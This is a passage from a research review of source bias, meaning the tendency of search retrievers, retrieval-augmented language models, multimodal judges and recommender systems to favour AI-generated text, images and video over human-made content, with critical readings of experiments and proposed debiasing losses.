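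The role of perplexity is unsettled. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and the scores of the relevance-trained retrievers across 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Most of those passages are about different things, so relevance accounts for most of the variation in scores, and perplexity could still determine which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher. However, Xion and Nejdl compared such versions and found no link. Perplexity is probably one marker of a wider style that retrievers learn from their training data, which would also explain why training on different text can reverse the preference.

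### When a language model reads the results

Search engines increasingly give the pages they retrieve to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of them. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, a preference for AI text can affect the results when the search engine retrieves pages and again when the model decides which ones to use.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on 1,000 passages from each of two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS MARCO. Each model first paraphrased the human passages, keeping the answers. Both models favored the AI versions by 0.13 to 0.37 points on a five-point scale when scoring the passages for quality. When the prompt asked instead how suitable each passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 had no significant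 preference, but Llama 2 still favored its own versions, by 0.56 points on NQ and 0.23 on MS MARCO.

In the second part of the experiment, each model answered questions using one passage written by a human and one it had written itself. When both passages gave correct answers or both gave wrong ones, GPT-3.5 relied on its own passage 57% of the time on NQ and 59% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 did so 52% of the time on NQ and 41% on MS MARCO. The researchers concluded that models have little self-preference when they answer questions.

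Position bias makes this null result less reassuring for GPT-3.5, which relied on whichever passage came first 72% of the time on NQ and 74% on MS MARCO. If it took the first passage regardless of content in some cases and chose by content in the rest, these figures imply that it preferred its own passage in about 62% of the content-based choices on NQ and 66% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 had much less position bias, and the same adjustment hardly changes its results.

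Accuracy mattered more than authorship. When the human passage was right and the model's own passage was wrong, both models relied on the human one 67% to 81% of the time. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 usually followed wrong passages it had written. The results may differ because Tan's models made the errors themselves, while in this experiment the researchers inserted false answers that the models had no particular tendency to give.

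How a passage addresses the question can also matter. GPT-3.5 strongly favored passages that a model had written specifically to answer the question, using them 86% of the time on NQ and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 used them 38% and 57% of the time. The tests used only 100 passages. A person could also write a page around a likely question, but AI makes it easy to do this for thousands of questions.

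*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favor sources labeled as human-written, and that authorship labels changed the quality of three models' citations by 3% to 18%. Live search results seldom carry such labels.

### What generative search engines favor

In *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its ordinary results, cite predictable text more often. In June 2025 they collected summaries for 4,060 queries and text from 98,477 websites that the summaries cited or the ordinary results listed. When a site's text had a perplexity one standard deviation lower, and so was more predictable, its chance of being cited rose from 47% to 56%. Perplexity had no such effect on the order of the ordinary results.

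However, the method may have created part of this difference. Ma and colleagues compared one short excerpt from each site. If the summary, written by a language model, cited a site, they chose the excerpt most similar to the sentence that cited it. For sites that appeared only in the ordinary results, they used the excerpt that Google displayed there. This selection alone could make the cited excerpts look more like AI prose.

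A second analysis is fairer because it chose each site's excerpt by its similarity to the same sentence. When an excerpt's perplexity was one standard deviation lower, the chance that the sentence cited its site was still about 1.6 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 4%. The preference for predictable text is therefore probably not just a product of the method.

Ma and colleagues also gave the excerpts from the first analysis to Google's Gemini model in random order and asked it to write cited summaries. Gemini also favored predictable text, which suggests that the preference comes at least partly from the language model rather than from Google's search system. But this test used the same excerpts, so it has the same selection problem. Neither test identified which pages AI had written, and people can also write predictable prose.

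When Gemini polished all the source texts first, its summaries cited more sites and contained more varied information. Polishing may have made some previously neglected pages easier to use. Because every page was polished, this doesn't show how an unpolished human page would do against polished ones.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) derives rules for writing pages that engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude models are more likely to cite. The rules include clear structure, concise language and claims with credible sources. Chatbots readily write this way, so these preferences could favor AI text even if its origin has no direct effect.

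Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found less support for formatting advice in 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and the search engine Perplexity. Among pages of the same website, headings, lists and question-and-answer blocks had no reliable effect on citations. Pages whose text closely matched users' questions got more citations. For ChatGPT, measured properties of the page explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of one site, while whether and where the page appeared in ChatGPT's own search results explained 32%. Every page ChatGPT cited came from that search.

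These results make the retriever especially important, because even an unbiased model can cite only the pages it receives. They don't show that ChatGPT's retriever favors AI text, since Chen and Koudas did not classify pages as human-written or AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looks for AI-generated pages among those that live engines cite.

Two mild preferences in a row could add up to a stronger one. Suppose that a retriever fills 55% of its results with AI pages from a collection that is half AI, as the relevance-trained retrievers did on average in Huang and colleagues' tests. If the answering model then favors AI text as strongly as GPT-3.5 may have done on NQ, with a share of 62% in an even choice, the odds multiply:

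$$\frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 2.0$$

About two-thirds of the citations would then go to AI pages. The two figures come from different systems and older models, and nobody appears to have measured both stages together in a current search engine.

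## Ranking tests with images and video

Image search engines usually work like dense text search, with one encoder for the query and another for the pictures. They rank pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and the query's. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It was trained on captioned pictures to move each caption's vector toward its own picture's vector and away from those of other pictures. If nearly all of those pictures are photographs, the encoders learn to tell photographs apart but get little guidance on how to score a photograph against a generated picture of the same scene.

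### Matching photographs with generated pictures

In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran the first of these tests on pictures. (This is a different group from the Xu of the résumé experiment.) A language model can rewrite a passage and keep its meaning, but the image generators of 2023 could not redraw a photograph without changing what it showed. The researchers therefore used Flickr30k and MSCOCO, where each photograph has five captions written by people. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one description, and Stable Diffusion XL drew several pictures from it. The researchers kept the picture whose vector, computed by a version of CLIP, was closest to the photograph's.

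Six retrievers then searched the photographs and generated pictures in one collection, using the original captions as queries. Four compare vectors, and the other two, NAAF and ViLT, process the query and the picture together. As in the text tests, the table gives the AI share of relevant first results, which counts only queries where one of the two matching pictures came first.

| Retriever | Flickr30k | MSCOCO |
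|---|---|---|
| VSE | 55% | 53% |
| NAAF | 56% | 50% |
| FLAVA | 87% | 68% |
| ALIGN | 54% | 53% |
| BEiT-3 | 50% | 50% |
| ViLT | 53% | 53% |

FLAVA is an extreme case. It ranked the generated picture first for 61% of the Flickr30k captions and the photograph first for 9%. The other five retrievers had little or no preference for generated pictures, and the difference shrank further when the top five results were counted instead of only the first.

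An even split may not be fair, however. Five volunteers judged which of the two pictures was more relevant to each caption. On Flickr30k, they chose the photograph 46% of the time and the generated picture 14% of the time, and called the rest equal. Excluding ties, they chose the generated picture 23% of the time. Even BEiT-3 ranked generated pictures too high by that baseline. The baseline is rough, because the volunteers may have recognized many of the generated pictures and marked them down for it.

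The design also has a weakness that the text tests avoided by keeping the queries from the model that rewrote the passages. The generator drew each picture from a merged version of the captions that later served as queries. Such a picture may contain little that the captions don't mention, while a photograph of a street contains many such things, so a retriever could reasonably score the generated picture higher. Xu and colleagues respond with the volunteers' verdicts and a second check. In that check, three retrievers searched each collection separately and did about equally well on both. But this would not reveal an undeserved bonus that was the same for every generated picture, because it would not change their order among themselves.

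### Retraining and the search for a cause

Xu and colleagues then trained VSE on versions of Flickr30k in which generated pictures replaced a growing fraction of the photographs. The more generated pictures the training set contained, the more strongly VSE favored them, and the worse it became at finding photographs. Xion and Nejdl later found the same tendency in text. Xu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which favored pictures spread, enter the next training set and become more favored. They tested only the training step of this cycle, and they used pictures from the same generator for training and testing.

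Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \sum \big[s(q,g) - s(q,r)\big]$$

Here *s* is the relevance score for query *q*. The sum covers a random sample of the cases where the generated picture *g* outscored the matching photograph *r*. When the sample included half of those cases, VSE's preference for generated pictures nearly disappeared, and VSE became better at finding photographs. When it included all of them, the share of relevant first results on Flickr30k that were AI-generated fell from about 53% to 18%. The method can produce almost any balance between generated pictures and photographs, so someone has to decide which balance is fair.

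The researchers also used the retrained model to investigate the cause. For each generated picture, they subtracted the original model's vector from the retrained model's. The differences were similar even for pictures with very different content. When the researchers added the reverse of this difference to the original model's vectors for photographs, the photographs overtook generated pictures in the ranking. They concluded that generated pictures carry extra information, perhaps like a watermark, that people can't see but raises the relevance score.

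The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Let *t*(*q*) be the query's vector, *r* the photograph's vector and *u* the reversed shift. If the score is a dot product, then

$$t(q)\cdot(r+u) = t(q)\cdot r + t(q)\cdot u$$

The second term is a bonus for the photograph. The shift was trained to lower scores, so applying its reverse should raise any picture's score, whatever the shift represents. The similarity of the shifts suggests that generated pictures share some trait, but not that the trait is invisible.

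Later research on CLIP suggests more ordinary possible explanations. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) notes that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to process its prompts, which could lead CLIP to rate its images as unusually close matches to their captions. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that CLIP scored generated images at least as high as real images from the web, although models trained on the generated images performed worse. Developers who filter training data by CLIP score could therefore let in generated images that are less useful for training than their scores suggest, which is one practical way for the cycle to start.

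Part of the bonus may not depend on the query. In *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), averaged CLIP vectors for captions lay closer to generated images than to real ones, even when the captions described other images. Text retrievers similarly learn to favor certain kinds of passages regardless of the query.

The trait may also be partly visible. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) paired photographs with pictures of the same content by newer generators, including Google's Imagen 3. CLIP's scores for quality, beauty, noisiness and sharpness overlapped only partly between the two groups. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) examined a direction among image vectors that separates generated images from real ones. Real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders and screenshots scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations further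 toward "generated" than real photographs. A retriever that favored this direction would also favor human-made illustrations over photographs. These studies concern the possible cause, but none of them ranks matched pairs for a query, so they don't show how large the advantage is for pictures by newer generators.

### Matching real and generated video

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Ghost*, extended the test to video. They used MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 clips with 20 captions each, and had GPT-4 merge each clip's captions into one description. Two downloadable generators, CogVideoX and OpenSora, then made counterparts for the 1,000 test clips. CogVideoX worked from the description alone. OpenSora made three sets, one from the description, one from the description and a frame of the real clip, and one from the description and the first half of that clip. The researchers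 checked the match by comparing CLIP vectors of ten frames from each clip, and did not ask people which clip fit the query better.

The generated clips were often easier to find even when no real clips were present. The retriever ALPRO, for instance, put the right clip first for 24% of queries when it searched the real clips alone and for 37% when it searched OpenSora's text-only set. A plain comparison would therefore overstate the bias. Gao and colleagues estimated what an unbiased retriever would do by interleaving the two separate rankings, with a coin toss to decide which source goes first:

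$$\text{rank}_{\text{real}}' = 2\,\text{rank}_{\text{real}} - c, \qquad \text{rank}_{\text{AI}}' = 2\,\text{rank}_{\text{AI}} - (1-c)$$

Here *c* is randomly 0 or 1. The normalized measure is the actual relative difference minus the relative difference this interleaving would produce. The table converts both differences to AI shares of relevant first results, with the expected share in brackets.

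| Source of AI clips | ALPRO | Frozen in Time | InternVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX, text | 69% (56%) | 78% (57%) | 58% (50%) |
| OpenSora, text | 69% (61%) | 74% (58%) | 45% (54%) |
| OpenSora, text and frame | 74% (55%) | 68% (53%) | 36% (51%) |
| OpenSora, text and half clip | 73% (57%) | 72% (55%) | 42% (53%) |

Not all video search models favor AI video. ALPRO and Frozen in Time favored it in every set, by up to 21 points more than expected. But InternVideo, by far the best of the three at finding real clips, put real clips first more often than expected in all three OpenSora sets.

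The results partly reverse lower in the ranking. On OpenSora's text-only set, InternVideo ranked real clips 74th on average and AI clips 27th, so it often put the real clip first but sometimes ranked it far down. ALPRO ranked real clips higher on average than the interleaving predicts. A combined measure of first, median and average places favors AI video in 10 of the 12 combinations of retriever and set.

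The correction for easier clips is also incomplete. Suppose a real clip and its AI counterpart each come first in their separate searches, but the AI clip fits the query much better because it was made from the captions. The interleaving gives each clip an equal chance of ranking higher, so the measure counts the AI clip's win as bias even though its better fit justifies it. Human relevance judgments would have helped to distinguish bias from a better fit.

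### Still frames and motion

To separate the effect of motion from that of appearance, Gao and colleagues shuffled each clip's frames in one test and reduced each clip to a single frame in another. The table shows what share of the relevant first results were AI-generated when the AI clips were ones OpenSora made from text alone.

| Retriever | Normal clips | AI clips shuffled | Both shuffled | Single frame |
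|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPRO | 69% | 72% | 73% | 58% |
| Frozen in Time | 74% | 72% | 77% | 61% |
| InternVideo | 45% | 42% | 55% | 64% |

All three retrievers favored AI clips when they saw only one frame of each clip, so appearance alone can produce the preference. Seeing the full clip strengthened the preference in ALPRO and Frozen in Time but reversed it in InternVideo. Shuffling the frames of both real and AI clips made InternVideo favor AI clips again, probably because it uses the order of events in real footage, which shuffling destroys. In a separate search, shuffling the AI clips hardly affected how easily any of the retrievers found them.

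Gao and colleagues conclude that both visual and temporal information cause the bias, but the evidence for visual information is stronger. Some of their normalized figures for InternVideo are doubtful because the model's published results for real clips alone are identical before and after shuffling, and identical to ALPRO's in the single-frame test. The shares in the table don't depend on those results.

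Training had a large effect. When the researchers trained a retriever further on 9,000 real clips, its first-place results moved 49 points toward real video on their normalized scale, which spans several hundred points. When AI counterparts replaced a fifth of those clips, the results were 90 points further toward AI video than with real clips only, a difference of about 22 points of AI share. The retriever was then more favorable to AI video than before any extra training. Higher fractions of AI clips increased the preference further. OpenSora made the AI clips used in training and in three of the four test sets, so part of the effect may be familiarity with one generator.

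Training InternVideo to score real clips above their AI counterparts replaced its bias toward AI clips with a much stronger bias against them. OpenSora's text-only clips never came first, and their average place fell from 27th to 294th. CogVideoX clips never came first either, although the training included none, which suggests that the two generators' clips share a recognizable trait.

The generators in both experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones make pictures and clips with fewer visible faults. That could reduce the bias if retrievers respond to something peculiar to old generators, or increase it if they respond to polish. Commercial search engines may also use the text around a picture, its popularity and users' clicks. Any of these could outweigh a difference of a few points in the AI share, though probably not one as large as FLAVA's.

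### Multimodal judges of captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, favor their own captions. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without.

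To separate bias from quality, the researchers standardized the average scores in two steps:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - m_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \bar{z}_i}{\tau_i}$$

*Φ* is the average score that judge *j* gives writer *i*. The first step standardizes each judge's scores using their mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, which removes differences in leniency. The second standardizes the results for each writer using their mean *z̄* and standard deviation *τ*, which removes differences in how good the writers are. A positive result means that, after both adjustments, the judge rates the writer higher than the other judges do.

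All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, with and without the references. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5, and GPT-4o's was 0.55. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Models built on Qwen tended to favor one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favored two successors that inherited parts of its training.

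These scores show how unusual a judge's rating is, not how many points higher it is. Suppose that after the first step, 11 judges give a writer 0.10 and the twelfth gives 0.12. The second step turns the twelfth judge's score into 3.3, the highest possible with 12 judges, and would do the same if that judge had given 0.90. InternVL2.5's 3.02 therefore means that it was nearly alone in how it rated its own captions, but the gap between its rating and the others could be small. One outlier can also hide a preference. Qwen2.5-VL's score rises from 0.49 to 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5, which rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions exceptionally low, is excluded.

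The preference for GPT-4o's captions was 1.08 when GPT-4o judged them itself without references, but 0.23 when a weighted panel of five judges scored them. The panel agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. No judge scored the human captions, so the study can't show whether the models prefer machine captions to human ones. For written critiques of photographs, Ghiasvand and colleagues found that the preference between machine and human writing depended heavily on the judge.

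### Judges of photographs and art

Tests of models as judges of pictures mostly compare generated pictures with one another. They still show a weakness in judging flaws that could put human work at a disadvantage. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a multimodal judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on how well a picture fit its prompt, but it was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found that GPT-4o agreed only weakly with human raters about anatomical errors, with a kappa of 0.15. Real photographs rarely have such faults, so a judge that overlooks them would fail to mark generated pictures down as people would, even if it does not favor generated pictures as such.

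Few direct comparisons of human and AI pictures use both human raters and a model. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) asked 27 visual artists and 26 other people to turn abstract shapes into drawings. A version of Stable Diffusion XL worked from the same shapes, sometimes with an idea from a person. The final set had 548 human drawings and 452 AI ones. Then 255 people rated the unlabeled drawings on qualities such as originality and vividness, and GPT-4o rated every drawing 30 times.

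People scored the human drawings significantly higher than the AI drawings. They rated the artists' drawings highest, those by other people and by AI with human ideas about equally, and those by AI without such ideas lowest. GPT-4o had no significant preference between human and AI drawings overall (*p* = 0.09). It rated the AI drawings without human ideas lowest, but those with human ideas the most original of any group. GPT-4o therefore had no detectable bias by the simple standard of equal scores, but it was more favorable to AI than people were. It also gave higher scores in general and distinguished less between the groups, so the difference from people may reflect poor discernment more than a preference for AI art. The AI drawings were also not the best that AI can produce, since the prompt asked for a child's drawing in one color.

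Other human baselines vary. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people gave two AI paintings an average of 3.3 out of five and two human paintings 3.2. They clearly preferred the AI painting in one pair and the human painting in the other, so the average is weak evidence about AI art in general. Baker, in *AI food images look yummier than photos, says study*, reports that people preferred generated pictures of food to photographs, especially when they did not know the source. According to the University of Oxford's account of the study, one possible reason is that people can find food that points at them unsettling, and generators often turn carrots or a slice of cake so that they don't point at the viewer. If a restaurant app's model chose generated photos 60% of the time, it might only be matching customers' preferences, but it would also be helping to sell dishes that look different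 when they arrive.

Position bias affects picture tests too. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) had multimodal models choose products from images of store shelves. The models favored products labeled A and products in certain parts of the image, and these biases explained an apparent preference for particular shelf heights. An experiment that always put the photograph on the left, labeled A, could hide a preference for generated pictures or falsely suggest one for photographs.

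Newer models are also much better at recognizing generated pictures. *DiffuSyn Bench* (Zhou and Hong, 2024) found that models were significantly worse at this than people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on 70 photographs and 140 generated portraits, after showing them four labeled examples. The best models beat the young adults, although some favored one answer far more than any person did. The study did not measure which portraits the models preferred. In the Queneau experiment, models chose AI text less often when a label revealed its source. A model that can recognize a generated portrait might mark it down without a label, but only if its task gives it a reason to consider the source.

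## Recommender systems: offline tests and simulated feedback loops

Unlike a search engine, a recommender gets no query, so it has to infer what people want from what they clicked, watched or bought before. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the standard design, in which one neural network turns the user into a vector and another does the same for each item. The system scores items as dense text search does, with the user's vector in place of the query's. It shows the highest-scoring items, records what the user does, and trains on those records.

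Source bias can enter this design in two places. The first is the item's vector, if the system computes it from text or images. An encoder that favors AI style would raise the scores of AI items, as it does in search. Some systems also use customer reviews. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes how customers may polish their reviews with AI and platforms may generate their own. AI text can therefore affect the score of an item that a person described. The second place is the record of behavior. If people click AI items more often, the recommender learns to show more of them. A recommender that identifies items only by number can have only this second kind of bias.

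### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop has a human-written and an AI-written listing for every product, and its recommender ranks the AI version higher 60% of the time. Many shoppers look only at the top of the page, so they see the AI versions more often and click on them more often, even if they like both versions equally.

The recommender then retrains on these clicks, treating the clicked listings as good matches and the others as worse ones. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a missing click may mean only that nobody saw the item. If AI style is more common among the clicked listings, the recommender may learn to score that style higher, and the next round would start above 60%. The clicks also change how the system represents each shopper. Someone who has clicked mostly AI listings gets a vector built mostly from AI text, which may be closer to the vectors of other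 AI listings.

### Source bias in product recommendations

Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested these steps in *Source Echo Chamber* with Amazon data on health, beauty and sports products. The recommenders used the descriptions of up to ten products a customer had reviewed to predict which product the customer would review next. Each of the four recommender designs used an older text encoder, either BERT or RoBERTa. ChatGPT rewrote every product description, and the recommenders then ranked the originals and the rewrites together. For 50 cases per category, three colleagues said which version they would be more inclined to buy. The researchers took the answers as evidence that rewriting did not change what people would choose.

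The experiment's three stages represent the past, present and future of AI content. In the first, the items to rank include AI text, but the training data and the customers' histories are entirely human-written. The table gives the AI versions' share of the ranking credit for the top five places, converted from the published relative differences.

| Recommender | Health, BERT | Beauty, BERT | Sports, BERT | Health, RoBERTa | Beauty, RoBERTa | Sports, RoBERTa |
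|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 54% | 59% | 59% | 57% | 49% | 51% |
| SASRec | 59% | 57% | 60% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| BERT4Rec | 54% | 59% | 58% | 56% | 52% | 55% |
| LRURec | 49% | 54% | 54% | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The recommenders favored AI text in 21 of the 24 combinations, with an average share of 56%. These shares understate how often the AI version ranked higher. If it always came first and its original always came second, it would still get only 61% of the credit, because second place earns 0.63 of what first place does. Rewrites by three other models did slightly better than ChatGPT's, with average shares of 57% for Mistral, 58% for Llama 2 and 60% for Gemini. (Llama 2 refused to rewrite nearly all the health descriptions, so its average covers only the other two categories.)

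Some of the advantage may be legitimate. The recommenders read only the first 100 tokens of each description, roughly 75 words, so a rewrite that put the main facts first would give them more useful information.

In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues replaced a growing fraction of each customer's history with AI versions of the same products, without retraining the recommenders. In all three categories, the more AI text a history contained, the more strongly every recommender favored AI text. This fits the idea that a history of AI text moves the customer's vector toward other AI text.

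The third stage closes the loop. A trained recommender ranks the mixed items, simulated customers respond, and the recommender retrains on their choices. A customer chooses an item only if it is relevant and the customer looks at it. The chance of looking at the item in place *k* is

$$P(\text{look}) = k^{-\eta}$$

A higher *η* means customers pay less attention to lower places. In the main experiment *η* is infinite, so they see only the first item. Suppose the two versions of a product fill the top two places and the AI version is first 60% of the time. When *η* is infinite, the AI version gets 60% of the views. When *η* is 1, customers look at second place half the time, and the AI version gets 53% of the views. When *η* is 0, they look at everything, so neither version has an advantage.

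In this loop, the preference for AI text grew from round to round before leveling off. On health products, the uncorrected recommenders had relative differences of −109% to −122%, so AI versions got 77% to 81% of the ranking credit. Many of the originals must have dropped out of the top five, since an AI version in first place with its original in fifth would get only 72%. Some recommenders for beauty products slightly favored human text at first but still came to favor AI text. The recommenders' accuracy scores for the top three places also fell by 3 to 16 points out of 100 between the first round and the twentieth.

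Zhou and colleagues also tried three other models of how customers click, which they trained on data. The bias grew faster with these, so the result does not depend entirely on the assumption that customers see only one item.

### The proposed correction

The correction starts by having a language model rewrite every item in the training data, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Training then penalizes the recommender for scoring an item and its rewrite differently:

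$$\text{loss} = \text{ranking loss} + \alpha \sum \lvert s(h,i') - s(h,i)\rvert + \beta \Big[\sum \lvert s(h',i) - s(h,i)\rvert + E\Big]$$

Here *h* is the customer's history, *i* is an item, and *h′* and *i′* are their rewritten versions. *E* is meant to keep the vectors of different customers apart, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the two penalties. The penalty is the same whichever version scores higher, so it should be less likely to overshoot than the Xu group's one-sided penalty for pictures.

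On health products with rewrites from several models, the correction brought the AI share of the ranking credit to between 47% and 52%. When ChatGPT had written all the AI text, the share ranged from 46% to 57%. Removing the penalty on items brought back most of the bias in three of the four recommenders. Accuracy after the simulated feedback loop improved in 8 of 12 combinations of recommender and product category, and the largest loss was 1.7 points.

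The method doesn't need labels for AI content, which are often missing. But it assumes that a rewrite should never score higher than its original. If a seller's clearer description helped customers find the right product, the correction would remove that benefit too.

### News recommenders

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with celebrity news in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*. They combined fact-checked stories with records of what 5,000 Twitter users had shared or commented on. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B paraphrased the true stories and rewrote the false ones in three ways, from a simple paraphrase to a new article based on the title and main content. Two news recommenders, trained only on human text, then ranked 20 human stories and their 20 AI counterparts.

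The bias toward AI stories appeared in every test but was small. AI stories took between 50.4% and 55.3% of the top five places, with an average of 52.3%. Since they made up half of the candidates, the average is an exposure ratio of about 1.05. The fairest comparison is between true stories and their paraphrases, because the content is nearly the same. Of the top-five places that went to either true stories or their paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases took 55% to 56% and Llama's took 51% to 52%.

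Hu and colleagues suggest that recommenders favor text with low perplexity, but their own rankings only partly support this. The AI articles based on a false story's title and main content had the lowest perplexity of the three kinds, yet they took fewer top places than the human-written false stories in all four tests. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, they took only 45% to 47% of the top places that went to false stories. Their content also differed more from the original stories, which may have outweighed any advantage in style.

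The later stages of this study add AI text to users' histories and then to the training data, but they measure a different outcome, how true stories rank against false ones. With human text only, true stories took about 56% of the top five places. This advantage usually shrank when AI text entered the system. When AI text entered the training data as well, false stories eventually overtook true ones in the tests with the most freely written fakes. The experimenters set the amount of AI text instead of letting simulated clicks determine it, so the study doesn't test whether source bias reinforces itself.

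### Language models as recommenders

Language models can also be part of the recommender. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that use them to produce vectors or tokens from systems in which they make the recommendations. It warns that AI-generated content may rank higher when developers use language models to add to their data. But Hu and colleagues did not test these newer recommenders, and nobody appears to have measured source bias in a language model that recommends news, products or music from a person's history. The shopping experiments are the closest evidence, although their agents worked from a stated request.

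Language models can also simulate users. *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (2024) describes a recommending agent and a simulated user that exchange feedback over several rounds. In tests for popularity bias and position bias, the loop resisted position bias. Using such a simulation to study source bias would create a new problem, because the simulated user might itself prefer AI text. The loop could then drift toward AI content for a reason unrelated to human users.

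### Assumptions that strengthen or weaken the loop

Simulations of feedback loops predate chatbots, and most concern popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) cites several in which the loop made popular items even more popular. These studies are useful here because they show which assumptions the result depends on.

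Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each round, users chose from their recommendations with a probability that depended only on an item's rank, and the system added their choices to its data. With all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average. Women had provided only a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes changed more than men's. Mansoury and colleagues describe the growth with this formula:

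$$\bar{P}_{t+1} = \bar{P}_t + \frac{K\,\theta_t}{|D_t| + K}$$

*P̄* is the average popularity of the films in the data, |*D*| is the number of ratings so far, and *K* is the number added in this round. *θ* is how much more popular the recommended films are than those already in the data. The formula assumes that *θ* is always positive, which guarantees that the average rises, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how fast. If new choices make up a tenth of the data, the average rises by a tenth of *θ*. If the system discards its old data and trains only on new choices, the average rises by all of *θ*.

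The loop in *Source Echo Chamber* is close to this second case, since each round of training uses only the latest simulated choices. A platform that kept years of clicks from before the chatbot era in its training data would drift more slowly. But old clicks are of little use for news, because stories quickly go out of date.

Exploration might also slow the feedback loop. *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that a system can use some recommendations to learn about items it knows little about, instead of always showing its current best guess. In the invented shop, suppose the order of the two listings is random a fifth of the time. The AI version would then come first 58% of the time instead of 60%. That is a small change in a single round, but exploration would keep supplying clicks on human listings that the recommender ranks too low.

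Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled people whose interests change with what they click or skip, with some items reinforcing interest more than others. In this model, random exploration usually slowed the narrowing of interests, but it could also speed it up by helping the system find the most reinforcing items. Even completely random recommendations eventually led to extreme interests. Preventing this required a pool of items that kept growing, so that the system never had to show any item too often.

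A growing pool might not protect human work, though. The limit applies to a single item or category, but thousands of new items can share an AI style. If most additions came from AI, users would keep seeing new items, but more and more of them would have the same style.

Users who dislike AI content could have a stronger effect. In the invented shop, if people see only the first listing and click AI versions two-thirds as often as human ones, the clicks divide evenly:

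$$0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$$

The AI advantage in ranking would then produce no advantage in the training data, and any stronger dislike would push the recommender toward human text. The simulated customers in *Source Echo Chamber* can't react this way, because their choices depend only on relevance and position. If people instead preferred AI listings, their choices would speed up the loop.

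Creators also respond to recommendations. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin and colleagues (2024) model creators who change their work to attract more users. They prove that such a system always polarizes and loses diversity, and that common ways of promoting diversity don't help. But recommending only the most relevant items can prevent the polarization. A narrow focus on the top results drives the feedback loop in the earlier model but stabilizes this one. The feedback-loop tests with AI text don't include creators who adapt their work.

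### From simulation to real platforms

*Source Echo Chamber* shows that retraining can give a recommender a strong preference for AI text even when it starts without one and its users have none. The result holds for a fixed set of products, each with one human and one AI description, and for users who never object to AI text. The experimenters chose these conditions, so the simulation can't show whether they hold on a particular platform. Real recommenders may also use signals such as location, time of day and recent activity, which could outweigh a small difference in style.

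Researchers often use simulations because they have no alternative. Mansoury and colleagues say the ideal test would use a live platform, but they had no access to one. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a review of methods for reducing bias, and found only 24 that tested a method through repeated retraining or with live users. The live tests mostly measured performance, such as how often people clicked, and seldom measured fairness. The review also cites simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after many rounds, so a single offline test is weak evidence that a correction will last.

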